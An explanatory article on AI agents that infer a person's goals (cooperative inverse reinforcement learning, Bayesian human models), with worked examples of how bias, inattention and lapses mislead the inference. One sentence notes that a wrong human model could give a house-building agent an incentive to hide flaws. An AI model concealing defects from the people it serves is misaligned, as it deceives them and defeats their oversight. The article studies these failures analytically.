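# Goal-inference agents and imperfect humans: distraction, divided attention and preferences changed by the agent

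## How does an agent infer a person's goal by interacting with them?

A goal-inference agent is an AI system that infers what a person wants from their actions and words, instead of starting with a goal specified by a designer. It assigns probabilities to several possible goals, updates them after each choice, correction or answer from the person, and acts on the result. A simple example is a shopping assistant that asks about allergies before adding the ingredients for a cake to the basket.

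Research on goal-inference agents grew out of the problem that people leave things out when they state an objective, and a machine that optimises the stated objective literally can go badly wrong. In a well-known textbook case, a vacuum robot is rewarded each time it cleans up dirt, so its best policy is to dump the dirt and clean it up again. Around 2000, machine learning researchers proposed inferring the objective from behaviour instead. Their method, inverse reinforcement learning, takes a record of what a person did and returns a reward function, which assigns a number to how good each outcome is for that person. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) made the observer a participant, and much of the later work on learning goals through interaction starts from its formulation.

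### The assistance game

An assistance game has two players, a person and an agent, who share one reward function. Only the person knows what it is. The agent earns exactly what the person earns, so it gains by finding out what she wants, and she gains by letting it know. Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL) is the original form of the game, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues write as

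⟨S, {Aᴴ, Aᴿ}, T, {Θ, R}, P₀, γ⟩

Here S is the set of possible world states, and Aᴴ and Aᴿ are the sets of actions available to the human and the robot. T gives the probability of each next state, given the current state and both actions. Θ is a set of reward parameters. Each θ in Θ represents one thing the person might want and determines the reward R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ) for every state and pair of actions. P₀, which both players know, gives the probability of each combination of starting state and θ, and γ discounts later rewards.

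The game begins with a randomly drawn starting state and θ. Only the person sees θ. At each step, both see the state, act, observe each other's action and receive the same reward, and then the game moves to the next state. In some later versions, such as the one in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026), the person acts first at each step so that the agent can respond immediately.

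An assistance game differs in two ways from watching an expert who acts alone. First, the agent's objective is always the person's reward, and only its estimate of that reward changes. An agent that simply adopted the reward function it inferred would, after watching people in the morning, try to get coffee for itself. Second, the person can act in order to teach the agent. An expert acting alone does the task as well as possible, which is often a poor way to teach it.

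Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show this with office supplies. A person makes two items, in any mix of paperclips and staples, while a robot watches. The robot then makes either 90 of one item or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ to her and a staple 1 − θ, with θ between 0 and 1. If θ is 0.49, she very slightly prefers staples. If she chose as though she were alone, she would make two staples, and the robot would conclude that she wants staples and make 90 more. The 92 staples would be worth 92 × 0.51, or about 47. If she makes one of each instead, she gives up 0.02 on her own turn, but the robot makes 50 of each and the total comes to 51. Making one of each is better than making two staples whenever 92(1 − θ) is below 51, so whenever θ is above 41/92. By symmetry, it is better than making two paperclips whenever θ is below 51/92. An expert acting alone would make one of each only if θ were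 exactly 0.5.

The same paper shows that the best pair of policies depends only on the current state of the world, the agent's current probabilities over θ, and the person's own knowledge of θ. This makes the game easier to handle, because the agent can summarize the whole history of the interaction in those probabilities and doesn't need to remember anything else.

### One cycle of question and answer

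Take a travel assistant that has to book a journey for a woman who wants either the fast trip or the cheap trip. Before it asks anything it gives each goal a probability of 0.5, which is its prior. It then asks her to choose between two tickets, one quick and expensive, the other slow and cheap. She picks the quick one. To learn from this, the assistant needs to know how likely that answer was if she wants speed, and how likely it was if she wants to save money. Bayes' rule combines these likelihoods with the prior:

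P(goal | answer) = P(answer | goal) × P(goal) / P(answer)

The denominator is the numerator summed over all the goals, so the new probabilities add up to 1. The assistant then either books a ticket or asks something else, and the new probabilities become the prior for the next round.

Everything the agent learns passes through P(answer | goal), and that term comes from the human model, the agent's assumption about how a person with a given goal chooses or answers. The standard choice is the Boltzmann model:

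P(answer | goal) ∝ exp(β × value of the answer under that goal)

The symbol ∝ means "proportional to", and β sets how reliably the person picks what is best for her. At β = 0, every answer is equally likely, whatever she wants. In the limit of infinite β, she always picks the best option, choosing at random among ties. In between, she is Boltzmann-rational, meaning that she chooses better options more often and makes fewer errors when the gap in value is larger. With only two options, she picks the better one with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−β × gap)). Since β and the gap enter only as a product, the model can predict the same behaviour from a careful person facing a small gap and a careless person facing a large one.

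In each question of the travel example, the quick ticket is better by the same amount if she wants speed, and worse by that amount if she wants to save. Let β times this gap in value equal 2. She then picks the ticket that suits her goal with probability 0.88. A "fast" answer is about 7.4 times as likely from someone who wants speed as from someone who wants to save, so it multiplies the odds that she wants speed by 7.4. Starting from even odds, one "fast" answer raises the probability that she wants speed to 0.88, and three in a row raise it to 0.998, or odds of about 403 to 1. A "cheap" answer divides the odds by the same factor, so one answer of each kind leaves them unchanged.

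How reliable should the agent take the person to be? Hadfield-Menell and colleagues varied this expectation for a robot that learned where to go on a grid by watching a demonstration. The robot lost least reward when it expected a moderately reliable demonstrator. If it expected random behaviour it learned nothing, and if it expected perfection too many different goals predicted the same path. (Treating every answer as optimal has further costs when the answers are not.)

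Lazarski and Fernández Fisac give a small example in which a higher β cannot correct the inference. A person and a robot are building one of two block shapes. At a certain point, the shape she wants allows one good move, placing a block at the side, while the other shape allows two, at the side or on top. She places her block at the side. If the robot assumes she is an expert acting alone, it expects somebody with the other goal to make this move half the time, so the evidence favours her true goal by only two to one. A robot that initially gave that goal a probability below one third still gives it less than one half, and completes the wrong shape. Placing the block on top would not have helped her either. They propose a robot that expects the person to choose moves partly for what they convey. It can then identify her goal from the block at the side in one step, though the guarantee holds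 only for a restricted class of games.

### Choosing what to ask

So far the assistant has asked questions without a method for choosing them. A common way to choose better ones is to pick the question with the highest expected information gain, a measure that Lindley proposed in 1956. It uses entropy, written H, which measures uncertainty in bits. Entropy is one bit when two possibilities are equally likely and zero when the outcome is certain.

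Expected information gain = H[answer] − average over goals of H[answer | goal]

The first term is the agent's uncertainty about what the person will answer. The second is the uncertainty that would remain if the agent already knew her goal. Their difference is how much the agent expects the answer to reduce its uncertainty about her goal. The ticket question scores 1 − 0.53 = 0.47 bits. The agent also can't predict whether she prefers a window or an aisle seat, but if seat preference is unrelated to speed or price, knowing her goal would not help it predict her answer, so that question scores zero.

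In *BED-LLM*, Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues (2025) had language models play Twenty Questions by this rule. A separate copy of the model, or in some runs a different model, gave the answers. In the paper's example, the agent knows that it is looking for a man born in the twentieth century. Asking whether he is European scores 0.80. The answer to whether he prefers thrash metal to death metal is nearly as hard to predict, but the question scores only 0.01 because even someone who knew the man's name could not say. The second term of the formula accounts for this difference. OpenAI's GPT-4o identified 86 of 100 celebrities with the full formula, 64 with the first term alone, and 45 when it asked whatever it judged informative.

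An agent can, however, keep collecting information that no longer affects what it will do. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent, REVOIR, that scores a question by the reward it can expect once it has the answer, minus the burden on the person of reading and replying. REVOIR asks only if this score is higher than the value of acting at once. The travel example shows how much this score can differ from the amount of information gained, if a right booking counts as 1, a wrong one counts as 0, and the burden of asking is ignored.

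| "Fast" answers so far | Probability of "fast" | Information expected from one more question | Improvement in booking expected from one more question |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.47 bits | 0.38 |
| 1 | 0.88 | 0.21 bits | 0 |
| 2 | 0.98 | 0.04 bits | 0 |
| 3 | 0.998 | 0.005 bits | 0 |

After one "fast" answer, a second question would still provide information, but neither reply would give the assistant a reason to switch, because a "cheap" reply would only make the two trips equally likely. Asking two more questions would raise the expected chance of a right booking from 0.88 to 0.96, because two "cheap" replies would outweigh the first answer. An agent that looks only one question ahead misses this benefit, a limitation that Nguyen-Hien and colleagues acknowledge in REVOIR. The method still did well in their tests. On ambiguous factual queries, with GPT-5.4-mini as the underlying model,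 two variants that pursued certainty gave answers of similar quality but asked 1.3 to 2.8 times as many questions. When the simulated user could correct a wrong answer afterwards, REVOIR asked fewer questions and relied on the corrections.

### Goals in plain language

In the original games, a designer lists the possible goals in advance, usually as numbers such as θ, but nobody can list everything a shopper might want. Agents based on language models instead describe goals in sentences and mostly keep the rest of the method.

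*Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (Ma, Qu et al., 2025) presents an agent called GOOD, which keeps a list of hypotheses about the user's goal, such as "I want cocoa" and "I want noodles". To obtain P(answer | goal), GOOD instructs a language model to role-play a person with each goal and measures the probability the model assigns to the user's actual words. "I'd like something sweet" is more probable if the person wants cocoa than if they want noodles, so Bayes' rule raises the probability of cocoa. GOOD also includes an extra hypothesis, a simulated person with no stated goal. If the user's words are most probable under this hypothesis, the list is probably missing the real goal, and the agent proposes new candidates.

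REVOIR uses a language model to propose a handful of possible intents and score how well each fits the conversation. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues avoid using raw word probabilities for the scoring because typos and text length can distort them. A simulated user then supplies imagined answers to each candidate question, and the agent uses these answers to estimate how useful it would be to ask it. On a benchmark of household cooking tasks with hidden preferences, REVOIR satisfied 56 to 59 per cent of the preferences, while a model trained specifically to ask clarifying questions satisfied 44 per cent. REVOIR also asked about a fifth as many questions as that model.

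Explicitly tracking hypotheses seems to help. When Choudhury and colleagues removed the step that discards hypotheses inconsistent with earlier answers, and relied on the language model alone to take the conversation into account, GPT-4o's success at guessing animals fell from 93 to 25 per cent. The evidence from GOOD is more mixed. Human raters saw no significant gain from the original version over a variant that acted on the conversation without tracking goals.

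A revised version of GOOD did better. *Open-Universe Assistance Games* (Ma, Qu and colleagues, 2025) extended the formal game to an unknown number of goals that can appear, become more specific or lapse during a conversation. For example, "buy cake ingredients" may become "buy vanilla cake ingredients for 12", with "don't buy dairy" added later. One version of the new agent drops the role-play and has a language model compare many pairs of goal sets, choosing the set in each pair that the dialogue makes more likely. The agent then acts on the sets the model consistently favours. Human raters scored its shopping baskets at 75 per cent, against 65 for an agent that worked from the full conversation alone, and its household robot at 63 against 44.

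All these results come from simulated users, played by a language model from a written profile. *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (Li, Tamkin and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments with 388 real participants. Its method, Generative Active Task Elicitation, prompts a language model (a 2023 version of GPT-4) to question a person for up to five minutes and then predict that person's judgements on new cases. Open-ended questions led to better predictions than participants' own written instructions in two tasks, recommending articles and judging which email addresses are valid. They did about as well as the instructions in a third, judging when stealing a loaf of bread is acceptable. The method keeps the cycle of question, answer and action but assigns no explicit probabilities to goals, so the results are evidence that questioning works with real people but do not test the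 Bayesian part.

### Three assumptions about the person

Once a designer has fixed the human model, the game reduces to a planning problem for the agent alone, and the best solution is best only for the person the model describes. Ma and colleagues say future experiments could study people who are distracted or dividing their attention, and people whose preferences change because of the agent's questions or persuasion. Most current designs assume that people give near-optimal answers, pay constant attention and have fixed preferences.

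The Boltzmann formula assumes that people give near-optimal answers. It allows for mistakes but assumes they become rarer as the stakes rise. Ma and colleagues call the model an oversimplification because people can be biased, short-sighted or unaware of what they value.

An agent assumes constant attention when it applies the same β to every answer. The travel assistant gives the third reply as much weight as the first, even if the woman tapped it while running to a platform. In REVOIR's user model, the person answers every question the agent asks, although Nguyen-Hien and colleagues did run one robustness test with an "inattentive" simulated user.

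Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL) defines the person's preferences, θ, as "static". They are drawn at random before play begins, and neither player can change them. Open-Universe Assistance Games allows the set of goals to change from one step to the next, but in its experiments each simulated shopper kept the same written profile throughout.

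## What goes wrong when the agent treats every answer as optimal?

People make both random and systematic errors. Random errors, such as tapping the wrong ticket on a small screen, have no consistent direction. Systematic errors push a person's answers in the same direction each time, as when someone regularly underestimates how long a journey will take. Collecting more answers tends to cancel random errors, but it makes the agent more confident in whatever conclusion a systematic error supports.

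The travel assistant from the earlier example multiplies the odds of one goal by 7.4 after each answer. Suppose the woman wants the cheap trip but answers carelessly, picking the cheap ticket only six times in ten. Starting from even odds, ten such answers bring the assistant to about 55 to 1 that she wants to save, when answers this unreliable justify only 2.25 to 1. The assistant is overconfident, but it has the right goal, and further questions will confirm it. Now suppose the fare leaves her account a month later, and the delay tempts her into picking the fast ticket seven times in ten, although she would rather have saved the money. After ten answers the odds are about 3,000 to 1 that she wants speed, and every ten more answers multiply those odds by about 3,000 again.

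With two goals and symmetrical questions like these, the assistant eventually infers the right goal whenever the woman picks the suitable ticket more than half the time, even if its value of β is wrong. More generally, a Bayesian agent with a wrong model of the person settles on the goal that best predicts the answers it sees under that model, which may not be the person's goal.

The Boltzmann model makes this worse by treating each choice as independent. Laidlaw and Dragan (2022), in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, define systematic suboptimality as deviations that are consistent over time instead of independent. In their example, a person walks to work by route A four days running, although route B is better for her. An agent that uses the Boltzmann model and knows her values still predicts route B on the fifth day. An agent trying to learn her values would count one habit as four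 separate pieces of evidence that she likes route A. *Learning (meta-)preferences* lists procrastination, another systematic error, among the irrationalities that do not fit a model of true preferences plus noise. Inattention mostly produces random errors, but these do not necessarily become rarer as the stakes rise.

### Updating on an assumption the agent knows to be false

Early critics of CIRL constructed cases in which the agent misreads a person even though it can predict exactly what she will do. In one case, the person has circular preferences. When she chooses between two options at a time, she picks A over B, B over C, and C over A. People do make such choices, for instance between gambles. When she sees all three options at once, she picks A, B and C in the proportions 1:2:3. The agent decides which options to offer, and it loses 1 point if it offers all three. It gives equal probability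 to two hypotheses, "B is best" and "C is best". A, B and C are worth 0, 10 and 5 under the first hypothesis, and 0, 5 and 10 under the second.

An optimal chooser would earn 10 from the menu of B and C whichever hypothesis was true, which no other menu can match. So the agent offers B and C, the person picks B, and the agent concludes that B is best. If the agent interpreted her choices with the Boltzmann formula, her choice from any other menu would have been evidence against this conclusion.

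| Options offered | Reward expected from an optimal chooser | What the person picks | Hypothesis her choice favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| B and C | 10 | B | B is best |
| A and C | 7.5 | C | C is best |
| A and B | 7.5 | A | C is best |
| A, B and C | 9 | A, B and C in proportions 1 : 2 : 3 | C is best, on balance |

Picking A over B is a mistake under either hypothesis, but a smaller one if B is worth only 5. A better agent would remain uncertain and look for other ways to find out what she values.

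An agent can misread a lack of ability in the same way. Suppose a person wants to solve a mathematical puzzle but cannot do it without a hint from the agent, and she gives up. An optimal player would have found the solution unaided, so the agent assumes that anyone who wants the puzzle solved is very unlikely to give up, say with a probability of 0.02. Someone who does not care would certainly give up. The agent's probability that she wants the solution therefore falls from an initial 0.5 to about 0.02. If a solution is worth 10 to her and giving a hint carries a penalty of 1, the agent expects a net loss of about 0.8 from giving the hint, so it withholds it.

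But the agent's model includes the fact that she cannot solve the puzzle alone. She would therefore give up whether or not she wanted the solution, so her giving up is not evidence either way. The probability should have stayed at 0.5, and a hint would have gained 4 on average.

In both cases the error is in P(answer | goal), the probability that the person gives a particular answer if she has a particular goal. The agent calculates this term as if she always chose optimally, and keeps doing so even after its world model has contradicted that assumption. Slight biases and Boltzmann-style noise usually do little harm, because the person's true goal still explains her behaviour best. With larger errors, the agent can become confident in the wrong goal. The same assumption can even give an agent that builds houses an incentive to hide their flaws.

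*Biased reward-learning in CIRL* makes the general objection that the game assumes people know their own values and are rational, or noisily rational in one specific way. A commenter replied that if a person can't figure out what she wants, we can hardly expect an AI system to do so. This reply may be fair for circular preferences, but the person with the puzzle knows what she wants.

The CIRL game itself does not require the person to be optimal. Hadfield-Menell's doctoral thesis, *The Principal-Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence* (2021), gives a method for solving CIRL games that accepts any rule for turning the values of a person's options into choice probabilities. The agent can therefore account for a person's errors when it plans, if someone supplies the right rule.

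### How much a wrong human model costs

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, compared the effect of a person's bias with the effect of modelling that bias wrongly. They simulated the people, because checking an inferred reward against a real person's true reward would already require assumptions about that person's biases. A rational planner picks the action with the highest sum of immediate reward and discounted future value, and they altered one part of this calculation at a time. For example, a short-sighted planner discounts the future too heavily or stops looking after a few steps, while an optimistic planner inflates the chance of good outcomes. They tested eight departures from rationality, including Boltzmann noise, at various strengths in twenty small random environments with 64 possible reward functions.

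When the agent assumed that a systematically biased person was Boltzmann-rational, its conclusions could be worse than if it had ignored her behaviour and kept its prior. For example, in a small grid with two rewards, a short-sighted person who plans at most four steps ahead walks to the nearby reward because she never considers the distant one. The agent assumes that she weighed both, so it infers that the nearby reward is worth nearly as much as the distant one, however large the distant one is.

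The agent did not need an exact model of the human to avoid most of this harm. In many cases an agent that assumed the right bias at the wrong strength still did much better than one that assumed Boltzmann noise. So did an agent that allowed for short-sightedness but used the wrong formula for it.

An agent with the correct human model can learn more from biased behaviour than from rational behaviour. In the random environments, this was true of every bias except loss aversion, at some strength of the bias and with enough data. Chan and colleagues also simulated drivers with four possible sets of preferences, so that identifying a driver's preferences would take 2 bits of information. A driver who planned seven steps ahead merged into traffic in much the same way whatever she wanted, so the agent learned less than 0.01 bits. A driver who planned only three steps ahead went off the road to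 overtake if she cared enough about speed and merged otherwise, so the agent learned about 1 bit. Noise can help for a similar reason. If someone choosing between two options makes more mistakes when they are close in value, the agent can use her mistakes to estimate how much better one option is, which it couldn't do if she always chose the better one. But Chan and colleagues acknowledge that the agent needs a precise model of the bias to benefit in this way.

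Modelling a very short-sighted person as Boltzmann-noisy is a large mistake. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) asked how much a small mistake in the human model affects the inferred reward. They measured the error in the human model by its Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the person's real behaviour, which is zero when the two sets of choice probabilities agree, and the error in the inferred reward by the squared distance between the agent's estimate of θ and the true value. Their agent chooses the θ that makes the observed behaviour most probable.

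They prove that even a tiny error in the human model can leave the agent badly wrong about a person's reward. For any task with continuous actions, any assumed human model and any set of observed actions, there is a possible person who differs from the model by an arbitrarily small amount, but for whom the agent's squared error is more than half the largest that the range of θ allows.

In Hong and colleagues' example, a person chooses a number between 0 and 1, and θ determines whether she prefers high or low numbers. The agent sees a single choice, say 0.9, and infers a high θ. But suppose that people with a θ below 0.001, who want low numbers, are also fixated on a tiny interval around 0.9, which makes them about a billion times more likely to choose a number inside it. If the interval is narrow enough, the fixation hardly changes their overall behaviour. But the choice the agent saw falls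 inside it, so a θ below 0.001 is by far the best explanation, and the agent's high estimate is almost as wrong as it could be. They consider this unlikely in practice, because the bias has to fall exactly on the actions in the agent's data.

They also prove a more encouraging result:

Expected squared error in θ ≤ (2/c) × average KL divergence

The average runs over the situations the person meets. The bound requires the log-probability of each action, as a function of θ, to have a single peak and to curve downwards at a rate of at least c. Roughly, making an option more valuable should never make the person abandon it. Somebody who prefers chocolate to vanilla, for example, should not switch to vanilla because chocolate has become better. The data must also single out one reward function. Since the bound applies to squared distance, halving the model's error reduces the guaranteed distance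 by only about 30 per cent.

Hong and colleagues derive a further bound on the model's error, based on the size of the bias, for short-sightedness and for mistaken beliefs about how the world works. These bounds guarantee little in long tasks. With a discount factor of 0.99, the bound for mistaken beliefs contains a factor of 10,000.

In Hong and colleagues' experiments, the error in the inferred reward grew no faster than in proportion to the error in the human model. They used three small grids and Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad and the agent had to infer the pad's position from how somebody flew. For a test with human data, they trained a policy to imitate ten players, who tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. As they gradually changed the agent's human model from a near-optimal player to this imitation,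 the reward error shrank. However, the agent only had to infer one number in each test, and the improving models were mixtures that already contained the imitation policy. A designer who improves a human model by guesswork has no guarantee that the changes will bring it closer to real behaviour. Hong and colleagues also give a simple navigation task in which the condition for their bound fails, and warn that relying on the bound there could lead to catastrophically bad inference without anyone knowing.

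### People who teach and people who are still learning

A person's errors matter less if she is trying to teach the agent. Hadfield-Menell tested this in ChefWorld, a simulated kitchen in which a person and a robot each prepare one ingredient, or nothing, at every step. Both score 1 if they complete the recipe she wants, but the robot does not know which recipe that is. If she acts as though she were alone, she prepares any ingredient her recipe needs. If she is teaching, she chooses an action that distinguishes her recipe from the others. In a version with two recipes, she prepares tomatoes if she wants soup and does nothing if she wants a sandwich, because the sandwich ingredients also go into the soup.

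The main experiment had three ingredients and four recipes. Hadfield-Menell varied whether the person taught the robot, whether she was rational or Boltzmann-rational, and which of those two the robot was trained to expect. When she taught, the pair prepared the right recipe more than 90 per cent of the time, and her errors reduced their success by only about 2 per cent. When she acted as though she were alone, they succeeded about 70 per cent of the time if she was rational and about 40 per cent if she was Boltzmann-rational.

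A follow-up used ten kinds of person. Five patterns of choice, one rational and four noisy, each came with and without a systematic preference for doing nothing. Hadfield-Menell trained the robot with one kind and tested it with others, and teaching again made the pair more successful and more robust. These errors are fairly mild, however, and all the people were simulated. In ChefWorld, the teaching actions also have to get the meal cooked, which limits how obscure a signal can be. Hadfield-Menell also studied a game in which the person's actions serve only as signals. The pair could communicate very efficiently in that game, but they could do arbitrarily badly if the robot decoded the message differently from how the person encoded it.

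Some people choose badly because they do not yet know what they like. In another of Hadfield-Menell's examples, a person drinks either coffee or tea each day. The one she prefers is worth 1 and the other is worth 0, but she has to try one to learn which she prefers, and making a drink herself reduces its value by 0.1. A robot might watch what she makes on the first day and serve it every day after that. Her first choice was a guess, so she gets an average of 0.5 a day from this robot, while she could get 0.9 a day without help. A better robot serves her a drink on the first day, so that she learns her preference, and lets her choose on the second. It then serves her choice from the third day on, which is worth 1 a day.

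He also measured how much an agent loses by mistaking a learner for an expert. A simulated person chose five times among four options whose payoffs she was still learning, and the agent estimated the payoffs from her choices. In the table, 0 is the score of the agent's prior, so a negative score means the agent would have done better to ignore her choices.

| How the person learns | Agent has the right model of her learning | Agent assumes she is an expert |
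|---|---|---|
| Usually picks what has paid best so far | 0.49 | −0.23 |
| Stays after a win and switches after a loss | 0.95 | 0.13 |
| Picks each option as often as it seems likely to be the best | 0.02 | −0.23 |
| Favours options that could still turn out well, with some noise | 0.03 | −0.30 |
| Follows the best long-run plan | 0.94 | 0.20 |

### Why behaviour alone cannot separate preferences from biases

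All these corrections require somebody to know roughly what errors the person makes. An agent might instead try to work out her errors and her preferences together. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that it cannot do this from behaviour alone. They describe a person as a reward function R and a planner p, which turns R into behaviour and contains all her biases. The agent can observe only the resulting behaviour, p(R).

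Any reward function is compatible with any behaviour, because some planner would produce that behaviour whatever the reward. If a woman always picks the fast ticket, she may want speed and choose well, want to save money and always choose the worst option, or have no preference and press "fast" by reflex. More observation doesn't help, since Armstrong and Mindermann already assume that the agent can predict her perfectly. An agent that knows nothing about the planner cannot rule out a loss at least half as large as the worst possible, whatever it does.

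Armstrong and Mindermann argue that choosing the simplest explanation that fits the data, as scientists often do, does not solve the problem either. Reversing both the planner and the reward function gives a pair that predicts the same behaviour and is about as complex as the true pair, but has exactly the opposite preferences. A planner that reproduces the behaviour whatever the reward, paired with a reward of zero, is simpler than the true pair because it omits any description of which parts of the behaviour are mistakes. These arguments are less rigorous than the first result because they depend on measuring complexity in a "reasonable" programming language, and nobody has settled what makes a language reasonable.

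*Strong implication of preference uncertainty* points out that in physics, two theories that always make the same predictions are interchangeable in practice. An assistant, however, has to act on the preferences it infers. If it thinks the woman wants speed, it will book the faster trip, and if it thinks she wants to save money but always chooses badly, it will book the cheaper one, although both theories predict the same taps on the screen.

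In practice, a designer can exclude the most extreme possibilities with weak assumptions. For example, the Boltzmann model assumes that people tend to choose what is better for them, which excludes the woman who always picks the worst option. An agent that considers only a few planners can also run tests to tell them apart. Suppose a person keeps taking a small reward nearby instead of a larger one far away. If the agent moves the larger reward closer, a short-sighted person will switch to it, but a person who dislikes it will not. Armstrong and Mindermann cite earlier work that inferred specific biases and preferences together, and they accept that existing methods can perform well on many well-specified problems.

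Such a test works only because the designer has left all the other planners off the list. Armstrong and Mindermann call such choices normative assumptions, and note that people must share some of them, since they often agree about when someone else is being irrational. More data will not settle the cases where people disagree. Asking the person directly may help, but her reply is also behaviour, so the agent needs some assumption about how honest and self-aware she is before it can learn from what she says.

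### Learning a model of the person's errors

One way to address these problems is to give the agent an explicit model of how people go wrong and fit that model to data. *Where Do You Think You're Going?* (Reddy, Dragan and Levine, 2018) did this for false beliefs about how the world works. For example, people tend to underestimate inertia, so a player's steering move that looks foolish may be sensible given how the player thinks the world works.

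In Reddy and colleagues' method, the agent first observes a person doing tasks whose goals it already knows. It searches for the beliefs about cause and effect that would make her actions close to optimal, then uses those beliefs to infer what she wants in new tasks. One training task is not enough, because the method could explain any action by supposing that she expects it to lead straight to the goal. The researchers therefore used several tasks, and in some versions assumed that she expected only outcomes that could really happen. In a study with 12 people playing Lunar Lander, the learned beliefs explained the players' actions better than the real physics did. The agent could also use these beliefs to help a player, by working out where she was trying to go and choosing the action that would actually take her there.

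The main difficulty is finding those training tasks. Reddy and colleagues report that recovering the right beliefs is usually too difficult if the goals of the training tasks are also unknown, which fits the limit Armstrong and Mindermann proved. The method also assumes that the player's beliefs stay the same, so it would not suit someone still learning the game. In 2019, Shah and colleagues tried a more general approach, learning biases of any kind from demonstrations on similar tasks. Hong and colleagues report that Shah's team concluded this is difficult without prior knowledge.

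Laidlaw and Dragan avoid having to specify a bias in advance. Their agent starts with a probability for every complete policy a person might follow, and gives higher probability to policies that earn more:

P(policy) ∝ exp(β × expected reward of the policy)

Because the person follows one policy, each action helps to predict the next. After seeing her take route A for four days, the agent expects her to take it again. In Overcooked, a game in which two players cook together, the method predicted real players about as well as a model trained on far more human data, and adapted to them within an episode of less than three minutes. But the method had to be given the reward function. If the agent had to infer that too, four days on route A could again reflect either a habit or a preference.

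These studies date from 2017 to 2022 and mostly use grids and simple games. The language-model agents of 2025 and 2026 obtain their model of the human differently. GOOD, for example, relies on a language model's role-play. A model trained on human writing may reproduce some common human errors without anyone listing them. Tests with simulated users can't establish whether it reproduces the right ones, because a language model also plays the user.

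## What does a distracted person's answer tell the agent?

An agent learns almost nothing about what a person wants from an answer she gives without paying attention to the question. Suppose the woman planning her journey takes a phone call and taps a ticket without reading either one. Her tap is a lapse, an answer unrelated to her preference. The Boltzmann model only accounts for mistakes by someone who compared both tickets and misjudged them, so an assistant using this model treats her tap as a considered choice.

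### How distraction differs from ordinary noise

Lapses are as common on easy questions as on hard ones, unlike the errors in the Boltzmann model. Much of what researchers know about lapses comes from perception experiments, in which a person or an animal reports, for example, which side of a screen a pattern appeared on. According to *Lapses in perceptual decisions reflect exploration*, subjects make some errors at a constant rate however clear the pattern is, and analysts who ignore this can seriously misjudge how sensitive the subjects are.

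Human volunteers in laboratories seem to lapse rarely. Wichmann and Hill suggested in 2001 that analysts assume a lapse rate of at most 6 per cent, and *Towards Metamerism via Foveated Style Transfer* (2017) adopted that limit in a study of how people perceive altered images. In rodents the rate can reach 10 to 20 per cent. Someone using an assistant on a station platform may well lapse more often than a volunteer in a quiet room, but these experiments did not measure that.

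Distraction also comes in stretches. Ashwood, Roy and colleagues (2022), in *Mice alternate between discrete strategies during perceptual decision-making*, studied 37 mice that turned a wheel to show where a striped pattern had appeared. They fitted a hidden Markov model, which assumes that the animal is in one of several unobserved states and that its current state affects which state comes next. For all 37 mice, a model with three states predicted the choices better than one in which lapses occur independently. One mouse was correct 90 per cent of the time when engaged. In its other two states it leaned towards the left or the right whatever the screen showed, and was correct only 60 and 58 per cent of the time. It had a 94 to 98 per cent chance of staying in the same state from one trial to the next, so a state lasted about 17 to 50 trials on average. The researchers also found persistent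 states in data from a human experiment.

When these mice were disengaged, their guesses were biased, and a distracted person's may be too. She might tap the ticket at the top of the screen, or accept the one the assistant has already selected. Or she might not reply at all, which the assistant could mistake for consent.

### The lapse model

The standard correction assumes that before each answer there is some probability, λ, that the person ignores the question and guesses:

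P(answer | goal) = (1 − λ) × Boltzmann probability + λ × (1 / number of options)

The travel assistant example shows its effect. The assistant starts from even odds, and the woman wants speed. She correctly answers three hard questions, in each of which β times the gap in value is 2. The assistant then asks an easy question, in which β times the gap is 8, offering a direct flight or a much cheaper overnight coach. She is on the phone by now and taps the coach. The table compares an assistant that uses the plain Boltzmann model with one that assumes λ = 0.1.

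| Step | Plain Boltzmann | With λ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Hard question: probability of the answer that suits her goal | 0.881 | 0.9 × 0.881 + 0.05 = 0.843 |
| Hard question: probability of the other answer | 0.119 | 0.9 × 0.119 + 0.05 = 0.157 |
| Factor by which one hard answer changes the odds | 7.39 | 5.36 |
| Easy question: probability of the answer that suits her goal | 0.99966 | 0.9 × 0.99966 + 0.05 = 0.9497 |
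| Easy question: probability of the other answer | 0.00034 | 0.9 × 0.00034 + 0.05 = 0.0503 |
| Factor by which the easy answer changes the odds | 2,981 | 18.9 |
| Odds that she wants speed after three "fast" answers | 7.39³ = 403 | 5.36³ = 154 |
| Odds after the "cheap" answer | 403 / 2,981 = 0.135 | 154 / 18.9 = 8.15 |
| Probability that she wants speed | 0.12 | 0.89 |

The plain assistant drops the right goal because of one careless tap. It expects an attentive person to get the easy question wrong about once in 3,000 times, so it considers three mistakes on the hard questions more likely. The second assistant can also explain the tap as distraction, and it gives a probability of 0.89 that she was not attending to the last question.

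With two options, the lapse model limits how far a single answer can move the odds. The largest possible factor is (1 − λ/2) / (λ/2), which is 19 when λ is 0.1. This limit protects the assistant from a stray tap, but it also makes the assistant learn more slowly when she is paying attention. Starting from even odds, one careful answer to the easy question would bring the plain assistant to near certainty, but would bring the assistant that uses the lapse model only to a probability of 0.95.

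The designer doesn't need to know λ exactly. In this example, the assistant's final probability for the right goal is 0.87 if λ is 0.06 and 0.86 if it is 0.3, but only 0.66 if it is 0.01. Setting λ too high mainly makes the assistant ask extra questions, while setting it too low makes it easier for an answer given during a phone call to mislead the assistant.

### Where the lapse model fails

The formula spreads careless answers evenly over the options. Suppose instead that the woman taps the first ticket whenever she is distracted, and that the assistant always lists the cheap one first. If she is distracted for more than about 43 per cent of the hard questions, she will pick the fast ticket less than half the time. Her carelessness is then a systematic error, and an assistant that expects her to guess at random when distracted becomes more and more confident that she wants to save money.

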